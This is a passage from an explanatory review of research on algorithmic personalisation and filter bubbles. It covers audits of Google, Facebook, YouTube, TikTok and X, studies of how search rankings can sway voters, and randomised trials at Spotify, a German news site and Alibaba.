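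DuckDuckGo replaced links to local sites with a placeholder, so that differences due to location would not count, and it published its data. But it had no identical accounts with which to measure random variation. It argued that if Google were merely testing changes, most people would still see the same page. This holds for a single test with a few participants, but several small variations can produce many different pages. If seven details of the page, such as which of two neighbouring links comes first, each varied at random between two options, there would be 128 possible pages, and about 56 per cent of 76 people would see one that nobody else saw, without any use of their profiles. Hannák and colleagues had already found that two identical browsers could get nearly the same links in a somewhat different order.

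The variation was also about as large in private windows as in normal ones. DuckDuckGo concluded that private windows don't protect people, because Google can still recognise them by their internet address and browser features. But private and normal windows would also vary by similar amounts if most of the variation had nothing to do with profiles. DuckDuckGo had more specific evidence from searches for "gun control", where a person's private and normal results differed by about one change on average, while two people's private results differed by nearly three. This fits its explanation, but a person's two windows also share a location, a computer and possibly a data centre.

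Google rejected the claim. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’* reports that Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, called it a myth that personalisation gives different people very different results. He said results differ mainly because of location, language, device type and time. Google has an interest in this answer too, and it doesn't count adapting results to location as personalisation. The independent audits are closer to Google's account than to DuckDuckGo's, although the 2020 experiment found that past browsing affected results even for signed-out users.

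### Newer audits

Few recent audits examine personalisation in ordinary web search. One of the latest, *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025), tested Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the spring of 2024. It placed bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York, and compared searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict with general ones such as "how to tie a tie". At first the bots differed only in location. Later tests added the local browser language, and then a browsing history of 20 news pages.

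Results for the conflict differed more between locations than results for general queries did. According to Damião and colleagues, however, *Location, Location, Location*, by Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, had found that location affected local queries more than political ones. Adding a browsing history increased the differences further, but the increase was statistically significant only for Google.

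The study reports more tailoring than earlier research, partly on the basis of rank-biased overlap (RBO) with *p* set at 0.7, which makes changes at the top of the page look large. Other measures gave similar results. The study doesn't show that Google catered to the bots' existing views. When the researchers classified news articles as leaning towards Israel or Palestine, they compared countries rather than browsing histories, and their human coders often disagreed with ChatGPT about which articles were neutral.

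In a much larger Australian project, the research centre ADM+S collected over 350 million search results from more than 1,000 volunteers in the year from July 2021. According to ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience 2.0*, results for generic queries were only minimally personalised, mostly to make them relevant to the user's location. Some results varied from state to state, but ADM+S found no evidence that they diverged widely by personal identity or ideology.

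*Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is another very large audit, though its data are from late 2020. It used daily searches for members of the US House of Representatives from all 435 congressional districts. Seven domains, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2 per cent of the 302 million results. This concentration gives a few sites a great deal of influence, but it suggests that Google was not leading each person to a separate set of sources. Newer work has partly moved on to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, which were the focus of an ADM+S audit of over 17,000 results in 2025.

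### What search shows people and what they choose

Audits show what a search engine returns for the auditor's queries. To study people's own searches, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded the results shown on volunteers' screens during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Their paper, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to*, compares the news sites in these results with the ones volunteers clicked on in the results, and with all the news sites they visited.

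They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The study's preprint, Robertson, Green and colleagues' *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
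|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was only slightly larger than the 0.026 gap between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and the wording of queries largely explained these small gaps in search results. The gap in people's overall reading was more than three times as large as the gap in the results they saw.

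The researchers concluded that users reached partisan news more through their own choices than through Google's ranking. This is convincing for Google Search, at least on desktop computers, where the researchers collected their data. It is less certain for the rest of people's browsing, because someone may reach a partisan site through a Facebook feed, which another algorithm ranks. The scores also apply to whole sites, so they would miss differences between articles in the same newspaper.

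In 2020, unreliable news appeared on only 0.72 per cent of the result pages that the average participant saw. That average alone would be misleading, because 7 per cent of participants made 90 per cent of all clicks from Google to unreliable sites.

There is also some evidence that search mixes audiences. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared visits to news sites through Google with other visits. Visitors who arrived through Google were more politically varied, with an average variance of 3.59 on a scale of political alignment, against 2.92 for the others. However, these figures describe each site's audience, which can include readers from both left and right even if each of them reads no other news site.

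### The queries that audits leave out

An audit gives every user the same query, but people choose their own words. Suppose Ruth searches for "benefits of nuclear power" and Omar for "nuclear power dangers". They would get different results even if the search engine ranked pages the same way for everyone, and an audit would record no personalisation. *Searching for affirmation* tested this with university students searching for information about the legality of abortion. Students with opposing attitudes used different words and got different results. Removing personalisation reduced the effect of the wording but didn't eliminate it.

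Auditors also tend to choose popular queries and average the differences across them. If a profile completely changed the results for two rare queries out of 120 and had no effect on the others, the average difference would be under 2 per cent. Those two queries could matter a great deal to the person searching, for example if they concerned an illness or a debt. Personalisation is also likely for ambiguous queries, since a profile helps more in interpreting "Wimbledon" than "what is gout".

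Google also suggests queries as people type, so searchers don't always choose their words alone. In their 2018 audit, Robertson and colleagues collected four suggestions for each starting term. Everyone got the same four for "2017 US President", but "China" produced 69 different suggestions across participants. Google attributes its suggestions partly to the user's search and browsing history and partly to trending topics in the area, and the audit doesn't separate these causes. If two people accept different suggestions because of their profiles, they will get different results even when the ranking is the same for everyone.

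## Records of what people see in feeds and on news sites

Feeds have no query that an auditor could send from two accounts at once, so researchers either collect records of what real people saw or set up test accounts and record what appears. Records from real people are ambiguous. If Omar's browsing history for March contains 30 articles about sport and two about politics, his feed may have offered him hardly any politics, or it may have offered plenty that he scrolled past. If the feed was personalised using his scrolling in February, his own taste also helped determine what it offered him in March.

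### Friends, ranking and clicks

Facebook's own researchers made the first large attempt to separate these causes. In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, analysed six months of logs for 10.1 million American users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles. They scored each news story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. A story was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, and the reverse for a conservative. The team's summary for Facebook, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of serious news that was cross-cutting at each step:

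| Serious news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Shown in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, nearly all of the loss came from who their friends were. Ranking removed about one percentage point for both liberals and conservatives, while people's choices about what to click removed two for liberals and four for conservatives.

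The paper also gives rates for the last two steps, ranking and clicking. Facebook was less likely to show people a cross-cutting story from a friend than a like-minded one, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. After the researchers allowed for a story's position in the feed, people were also less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, by 6 per cent for liberals and 17 per cent for conservatives. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited what they read more than the algorithm did. By these rates, that holds for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking.

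The steps are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Facebook's ranking used people's past clicks, so part of its effect reflects their earlier choices. Facebook also recommends friends, so part of the first loss may reflect the company's choices. Messing later acknowledged in a blog post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, that the paper had overlooked this by emphasising individual choice. Only 9 per cent of American users stated an affiliation, so the study left out most Facebook users.

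### Why a later Facebook study disagreed

*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) found high segregation between liberal and conservative audiences during the 2020 US election. The study used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with the news that did appear and the news people engaged with. Segregation rose at each step. The study also found a large set of sources with an exclusively conservative audience, with no equivalent among liberals. These sources carried most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

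Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A common index of segregation is the average conservative share of the audience for the news that conservatives see, minus the same average for the news that liberals see. It is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common. Suppose a newspaper publishes two columns. Ninety conservatives and ten liberals read the first, and ten conservatives and ninety liberals read the second. If we count by column, the average is 82 per cent for conservatives and 18 per cent for liberals, so the index is 0.64. If we count by newspaper, the audience is evenly mixed and the index is 0.

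González-Bailón and colleagues calculated segregation both by website and by individual page. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that ranking increased segregation by website but made no meaningful overall difference by page. He suggested in his blog post that Facebook might rank links to mixed sites such as YouTube lower. For example, half the links available to each side might go to partisan sites, and the other half to YouTube videos that only that side watches. If ranking removes the YouTube links, the index by website rises from 0.5 to 1, while the index by page stays at 1.

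González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news from friends and from Facebook pages, which are the public profiles of organisations and public figures, but greatly reduced it in news from groups. The 2015 study covered only news from friends, and both sets of data show that ranking increased segregation in that category. Messing thought the increase was slight, while González-Bailón and Lazer considered it substantial.

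The two teams also asked different questions. Bakshy and colleagues compared the effect of ranking with the effect of clicking and found that ranking had the smaller effect, at least on average. González-Bailón and colleagues looked at whether segregation rose after ranking, which can happen even if clicking has the larger effect.

The 2015 study also missed a major source of segregation. In *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer told Northeastern Global News that a substantial part of the segregation came from pages and groups rather than from sharing between users. People choose which pages to follow and groups to join, so this is partly self-selected personalisation, although Facebook also recommends both.

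### Slant within a newspaper

Scoring by website was also standard in research on browsing. Flaxman, Goel and Rao's 2016 study of online news, for instance, judged an outlet's slant by its audience. Such a score would miss differences within an outlet if, on Facebook, Democrats saw the left-leaning columnists of the *New York Times* and Republicans saw the right-leaning ones.

In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 4,400 articles that human raters had scored from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to score about a million articles that the 100 most-visited American outlets published in 2019. About two-thirds of the variation in slant was among articles from the same outlet. On Facebook, the average article that Republicans read differed from the average article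 that Democrats read by about as much as the conservative *Washington Times* differs from the *Washington Post*. Scoring outlets rather than individual articles would have missed a third of that gap. The Facebook gap was 2.4 times as large as the one for news that people reached through search engines.

Because this method scores the text and not its readers, it can distinguish between people reading different articles and people reading articles with different slants. If Ruth and Omar live in different towns and each read only moderate local news, they have no articles in common, so a segregation index would be at its maximum, but Braghieri and colleagues' measure would be zero.

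Braghieri and colleagues attributed 82 per cent of the gap to what appeared in people's feeds and the rest to what people selected from them. Their measure of the feed includes the effects of friends, pages and groups as well as ranking, so the result does not necessarily contradict the 2015 paper's emphasis on choice. In the 2015 figures for liberals, too, most of the loss happened before anyone clicked. They roughly estimated that if feeds simply reflected what friends shared, the gap in what people saw would be 59 per cent of its actual size. The remaining 41 per cent includes the effect of the pages people chose to follow as well as that of the algorithm.

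### Does a reader's range shrink?

In *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual people's reading narrows over time, which snapshots of millions of users can't show. They used browsing histories covering about a year, donated by 179 people in the Netherlands. They measured the variety of outlets and topics each person read, and compared news reached through search or social media with news reached by going directly to a site.

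They separated differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose Omar gets most of his news from social media and reads four outlets in a typical week, while Ruth rarely uses it and reads eight. Comparing them suggests that social media narrows reading. But if each of them reads one more outlet in weeks when they use social media more than usual, it widens reading for both. Kiddle and colleagues warn that overall averages can hide such patterns.

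For the same person, search and social media increased the variety of both outlets and topics. The gain in outlets shrank somewhat with sustained use, but the gain in topics showed no such decline. This gives some support to the claim that personalisation narrows what people see, although readers may still have had more variety than if they had visited sites directly. The platforms may have adapted to their users' favourite outlets, or the users may have settled on favourites on their own. Browsing histories can't distinguish these explanations because they omit whatever a feed offered and the reader ignored.

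*Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) uses six months of data on roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews, including every story that appeared in their feeds and which ones they chose. Some users consistently preferred negative news more than others did, and their personalised feeds reflected those differences. But a feed could match a reader's existing taste for negative news without making the reader any more negative.

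### Taking away the viewer's choice on YouTube

Researchers have mainly used YouTube to test a stronger version of the narrowing claim, that recommendations lead people step by step down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded which recommendations people saw and which they followed. When people were watching a video from an extremist channel, 54.3 per cent of the recommendations they saw led to extremist channels or to a milder category called "alternative". Among the recommendations they followed, the figure was 73.8 per cent. Viewers were therefore more likely to follow these recommendations than others, though these already made up over half of what YouTube showed them. Recommendations to alternative and extremist channels were rare overall.

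Even this comparison can't fully separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's, since earlier viewing affects later suggestions. Haroon and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, therefore argued for test accounts that researchers first train on chosen videos. Tech Policy Press's *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* reports on one such audit, in which the first home-page recommendation matched the account's politics 65.5 per cent of the time for far-right accounts and 58.0 per cent for far-left ones. But the researchers had trained each account entirely on videos of one ideology, and few real viewers have such a uniform history.

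Another team gave its test accounts real people's histories, as described in Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024). Some bots then copied what a real user went on to watch, while others started from the same video and followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, a difference the researchers attributed to users' own preferences. This is good evidence that the recommender doesn't pull people towards the extremes by itself. But a bot that follows recommendations also stops giving YouTube the partisan clicks that the real user would have given it, so the test leaves out the feedback between the user's choices and the recommendations.

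In the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a strong correlation between the political content people watched on YouTube and what they viewed elsewhere. They took this as a sign that people's preferences mattered most, but people could also acquire those preferences on YouTube and carry them to other sites.

For *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) asked 1,639 American users in autumn 2020 to sign in to their own YouTube accounts, start from one of 24 assigned videos and click through a series of recommendations. One group clicked on whatever interested them most, while the other followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second recommendation. A browser plug-in recorded everything YouTube suggested.

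Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users, but only when they could choose freely. When they followed fixed rules, the difference disappeared, even though YouTube still had each person's history. The politics of the current video best predicted the next recommendations, and only the last two videos or so had much influence. The long-term profile had little effect, so the current video worked rather like a search query.

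Brown and colleagues found that as people kept clicking, the political range of YouTube's recommendations narrowed and moved towards moderately conservative videos, for Democrats as well as Republicans. They found no general path towards each side's extremes. This shared shift fits the common-tilt claim better than the idea of a personal bubble. An earlier report on the project, Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, noted that the cause could be the algorithm or a conservative lean in YouTube's library.

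The earlier version, a 2022 preprint titled *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, covered 527 users, all following fixed rules, and concluded that the algorithm pushed users into mild echo chambers. The effect was always very small, but the 2026 version attributes it mainly to the users. The Brookings report also counted 14 users, about 3 per cent, whose recommendations became both extreme and narrow. Across YouTube's whole audience, that share would be a great many people. All these results come from single sessions in one season, so they can't rule out slower changes.

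### Cooking videos and politics on TikTok

A test account can run for longer than a volunteer's session. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts through American internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts began by searching for an assigned subject and watching 25 videos that took an assigned side. They then spent about an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" feed, usually for 15 days. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video from its description and soundtrack. If a video matched the account's subject and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account moved on after a second or two.

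Thirty-two accounts began with a single contested subject, but also liked any cooking video that came up. Each subject had eight accounts, which together received very different numbers of videos about it:

| Subject | Videos received on that subject |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Politics soon filled 60 to 80 per cent of the feed for accounts interested in politics. For accounts interested in the other three subjects, cooking eventually dominated the feed. Another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a contested subject, and cooking dominated their feeds almost immediately. Watching 25 more videos on the contested subject after three days made little difference.

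So the same behaviour produced a narrow feed for one interest and almost completely removed another. Pecher and colleagues saw signs that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. They noted that vaccination and US politics have similarly popular hashtags, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. But their accounts liked every cooking video they were shown, which led TikTok to show more of them. An account that ignored cooking might have kept seeing more videos on its original subject.

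Accounts that began on one side of US politics continued to get mostly videos from that side, without drifting further either way. Four more accounts liked videos from both sides equally, but their feeds leaned left and moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (every political video is left-leaning) to 1 (every one is right-leaning). Some audits around the 2024 election had found that TikTok leaned right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in early 2026 may have contributed to their result, and four accounts are too few to establish a general lean.

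### AI agents on X

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave their test accounts more varied behaviour. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and survey research on political types, and ran 80 accounts for each. They used GPT-4o to simulate the persona's response to every post, which could be to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For 24 days from election day in November 2024, they split each account's time between X's ranked "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed.

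The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in "For You" than in "Following". An asterisk marks differences that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Kind of post | Share of "Following" | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
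| Polarising | 14.0% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

These are relative changes. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts rose by 23.3 per cent, from 14.9 to about 18.4 per cent of the feed.

The right-leaning personas got more posts from their own side and fewer from the other, as they would in a filter bubble. The left-leaning personas instead got more posts from their opponents, and far more toxic posts. The increase in right-leaning posts was about the same for both groups, so the feed appears to tilt right for both and to narrow only for the right-leaning personas.

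The comparison between "For You" and "Following" measures more than the effect of ranking, because "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X also influenced the "Following" feed, since the personas had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions.

Morosini and colleagues also gave some accounts a different age, location or gendered name while keeping the persona's instructions the same. Averaged over all personas, no effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, while about 13 would be expected by chance. X apparently responded to these details, but in different directions for different personas.

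The agents were instructed to engage with at least one in every five posts, a far higher rate than Narayanan estimates for real users. Their accounts were also new, and X may rely on different signals for long-time users.

An audit's results also depend on which actions its test accounts take. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, used test accounts to compare how home pages respond to different actions. YouTube responded most to likes and watching, and Reddit almost entirely to the communities a user had joined. X responded moderately to follows and weakly to most other actions. An audit that relies on likes could therefore find strong personalisation on YouTube and miss most of it on Reddit.

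Habib and colleagues also found that X gave political content lower priority when responding to users' actions, while Morosini and colleagues found 14 per cent more political posts in "For You" than in "Following". Habib's team published its results before the election and Morosini's collected its data just after it, so X may have changed in between. The findings could also both be true at once, if liking a political post has only a weak effect on what X recommends but X still recommends a lot of politics to everyone.

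## Experiments that replace a common selection with a personal one

Researchers can't tell from a log of Omar's reading what he would have read if the platform had given him the same selection as everyone else. But they can estimate the effect of personalisation on groups by randomly giving some people a common selection and others a personal one. The groups start out alike on average, so any later difference must come from the selection or from chance. A common selection also influences people, and experiments with biased search results suggest how much.

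### How far a shared ranking can move people

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change how people intended to vote. Epstein (2023) presented the paper to a US Senate committee. Robertson later led the audits of Google that found little personalisation in political results.

Four of the five experiments asked Americans about Australia's 2010 election, because few of them would know the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which listed 30 real web pages about the candidates, and chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,100 people from all 50 states,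 the ranking made a large difference:

| Ranking | Would vote for Gillard before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Favours neither | 48% | 54% |
| Favours Abbott | 45% | 33% |

The researchers had disguised the bias by swapping the third result with one from near the bottom of the list, and over 90 per cent of people gave no sign of noticing the bias. The researchers acknowledged that this figure may be too high, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people.

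Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment with a measure they called "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters across all the groups that saw biased rankings. In this experiment, the number of supporters rose from 701 to 961, or 37.1 per cent. Three smaller experiments in San Diego, with 102 people each, gave increases of 48.4, 63.3 and 36.7 per cent.

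Katharina Zweig objected in *Watching the watchers* that this measure adds up the gains for all the candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. The paper she criticises describes the measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, and she is right that this description is wrong. The net gain was 260 people, about 19 per cent of the 1,400 who saw a biased ranking. Her objection is weaker against the paper's estimates of winning margins. If 200 undecided voters are split evenly and one candidate's support then grows by 37 per cent, from 100 to 137, the other candidate is left with 63. The lead is 74 votes, which is 37 per cent of 200.

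The fifth experiment was much closer to a real choice. During India's 2014 general election, 2,150 people who had not yet voted saw rankings that favoured one of the three main candidates. The number who supported the candidate favoured in their ranking rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6 per cent. Zweig calculated that each ranking moved between 2 and 4 per cent of the people who saw it towards the favoured candidate.

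The Indian participants knew the candidates well and were living through the campaign, whereas the Americans had little information beyond what Kadoodle gave them. Familiarity also mattered within the large American experiment, where the measure was 38.7 per cent for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 per cent for those who said they knew more. The higher figures therefore apply better to an obscure local election, or perhaps an unfamiliar medical question, than to a presidential race.

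The paper's abstract says that biased rankings can shift preferences by "20% or more". Zweig traced this to the Indian experiment, where the measure rises from 10.6 to 19.8 per cent if 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate are left out. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search company could use customised rankings to avoid showing such people the biased results. The 20 per cent figure therefore depends on personalisation, which none of the experiments tested. It also depends on the company identifying these people in advance, whereas the researchers identified them afterwards. If 20 people changed their minds in each direction at random, leaving out the 20 who moved away from the favoured candidate would make a ranking that had no effect look effective.

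Epstein often quotes an even higher figure, 80 per cent, which comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment. Zweig pointed out that testing enough small groups will produce a few extreme results by chance.

### Later replications

Epstein's group has repeated the basic result several times. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, reported a shift of 39.0 per cent in new experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Epstein and Robertson (2016) reported that a warning about bias reduced the shift to 22.1 per cent, and a stronger warning reduced it to 13.8 per cent. In the ordinary search condition of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, with 208 people, the shift was 44.1 per cent.

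*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* offers an explanation for such large effects. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top, so people learn to trust high-ranking results. They then carry that trust over to questions that have no single right answer.

Independent tests have found weaker effects, or none. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild views on debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied how far the order favoured one side. The order did not affect how much their attitudes changed. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they read. If so, a ranking influences attitudes mainly when people leave some results unread, which is more likely with Kadoodle's five pages of results than with a short list.

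*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) varied the amount and timing of bias in search results over a series of queries. These variations did not significantly change the effect of people's confirmation bias on their attitudes. Timing mattered for users who scored low on openness, but the groups were unbalanced, so this result is tentative.

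It is also unclear how long any shift lasts. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the shift they measured might fade within hours, though they expected repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, from Epstein's group, argues that a series of similarly biased exposures can produce increasingly large shifts. Even if they can, voters also hear from the other side between searches.

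### Popular podcasts or personal ones

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared a common selection of podcasts with a personal one. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. One group got podcasts that a model had picked for each person, mainly from their music listening. The other got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Because these popular lists already varied between demographic groups, a single list for all users might have produced a larger contrast.

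The personal selection increased listening by 28.9 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have listened to any podcast. Listening remained rare, at under 0.1 podcasts per user on average in both groups.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated each listener's entropy:

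entropy = −Σ *s* × ln(*s*)

where *s* is the share of a person's listening that goes to each category. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. A 90 to 10 split between comedy and news scores about 0.33, and an even split about 0.69. Average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower among listeners who received personal selections.

Part of that difference could reflect who was listening. A newcomer who tries one comedy podcast has an entropy of 0, which lowers the average even though her listening has not narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened to podcasts under either selection, and found that these listeners' entropy fell too.

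Differences between listeners grew at the same time, with a measure of how far each person's mix of categories lay from the average mix rising by 6 per cent. Listening also became less concentrated on the most popular podcasts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every podcast gets equal listening and approaches 1 if one podcast gets all of it, fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Spotify's personal selections thus reduced individual diversity and increased aggregate diversity, as in the example of Ruth, Omar and the six articles.

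Listeners with personal selections also chose a slightly narrower range elsewhere in the app, where Spotify had changed nothing. The recommendations may have begun to shape what people looked for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the trial ended, so two weeks of personal recommendations apparently didn't create a lasting habit.

### One place on a German homepage

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran a similar comparison with news. From December 2017 to May 2018, each time a reader opened the homepage of a large German news site, the site randomly showed either the editor's order or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article for that reader. The algorithm estimated which subject the reader was most likely to click on, using the reader's own history and what other people were currently reading. It could choose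 only from about 80 articles that the editor had put on the homepage.

The same readers saw both versions on different visits, so the researchers could compare each reader's behaviour with and without the personal choice. In this comparison, fourth place got about 4 per cent more clicks with the personal choice. A simple average across all visits showed 1.1 per cent fewer clicks, partly because the site knew little about many of its visitors. The editor's choice got more clicks from readers who had made up to three earlier visits. The algorithm's choice got more from around five visits, and after 50 visits it got 18.5 per cent more than the editor's. Data from later visits added little.

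Old data also quickly became less useful. In January 2018 a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data for six days, and its choices got about 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's. The editor also had an advantage on days with surprising news, such as a turn in the talks to form a government or a German gold medal at the Winter Olympics.

The personal choice narrowed what people read. To measure concentration, the researchers squared the share of a reader's clicks that went to each broad subject and added the results. A reader who divides her clicks 60 to 40 between politics and sport scores 0.52, and one who divides them 80 to 20 scores 0.68. For clicks on fourth place, concentration was 6 per cent higher with the personal choice. Concentration hardly changed while the algorithm relied on other readers' clicks, but increased as the reader's own history grew.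 Readers whose range was narrow before the trial narrowed it further.

This is stronger evidence for the narrowing claim than a browsing history, because readers were randomly assigned to a version. It also connects the narrowing to the profile, since ranking by everyone's clicks had little effect. But fourth place received only about 3 per cent of the site's clicks, so the change in anyone's total reading was small. The topics were also too broad to show whether readers saw fewer points of view. The trial's registry entry, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), lists changes in what people read among its questions, but it is dated after the trial ended, so it can't show that the researchers planned this analysis in advance.

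Narrowing did not always mean less politics. Readers who never used a laptop or desktop computer gave politics a larger share of their clicks when they saw the personal selection. Someone who cares mostly about politics can become better informed about it while reading a narrower range of news.

Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), in the published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm*, calculated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13 per cent. Under this combination, the editor would choose when personal data was scarce. That would probably reduce narrowing among new readers, but readers with long histories, for whom narrowing was strongest, would still get personalised selections.

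### Taking the profile away at Alibaba

In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) removed personalisation instead of introducing it. They worked with Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, to simulate a law against using personal data in the recommendations on its home page. The trial covered 555,800 customers, and according to Harvard Business Review (2024), the company removed all personal data from the recommendations for half of them.

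Without that data, Alibaba's system concentrated its recommendations on fewer products. Mainstream products and larger sellers got more exposure, and niche sellers lost the most. Customers clicked and browsed much less, and purchases fell by 81 per cent.

This supports Eric Goldman's argument that personalisation weakens the "winner takes all" effect of a single list. The fall in purchases is a less certain guide to the effects of a real law, because Alibaba removed the data from a system designed to use it. A shop that had to operate without profiles could redesign its home page around categories, editors' choices or search.

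### Why the results differ from the prediction

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, recommendations could widen each person's range while concentrating sales on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues cite a trial at an online shop, by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), that found much the same. Spotify's trial found the reverse. The studies differ in what the personal recommendations replaced:

| Study | Replaced by personal recommendations | One person's range | Variety across people |
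|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations | no recommendations | can widen | can fall |
| Lee and Hosanagar's trial | no recommendations | unchanged or wider | fell |
| Holtz and colleagues, on Spotify | a list of popular podcasts | narrower | rose |
| Sun and colleagues, at Alibaba | recommendations without personal data | not reported | rose |

Fleder and Hosanagar noted that a recommender can increase diversity when it replaces a bestseller list. A bestseller list shows everyone the same items, so replacing it with personal lists can only make what people see more varied.

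The type of algorithm probably matters too. Lee and Hosanagar tested collaborative filtering, which tends to favour products that already sell. Spotify's model matched podcasts to people's taste in music. It also used data collected before the trial and didn't update its recommendations, so popular podcasts couldn't gain from the feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated.

Holtz and colleagues also suggested that the results differed because they had measured categories, while earlier studies had measured sales of individual products. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because their Gini coefficient, which measures concentration across individual podcasts, also showed less concentration.

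The Spotify and Alibaba trials are more relevant to the question of shared against personal ranking, because people who lose a personal selection usually get a common one instead. Both trials suggest that a common selection concentrates attention on fewer items. Lee and Hosanagar's result is more relevant to a site adding recommendations for the first time.

### Switching personalisation off

Newer trials have asked users to turn off personalisation themselves, much as they can under EU law, which requires an option without profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interprets the right to this option as also covering personalised advertisements.

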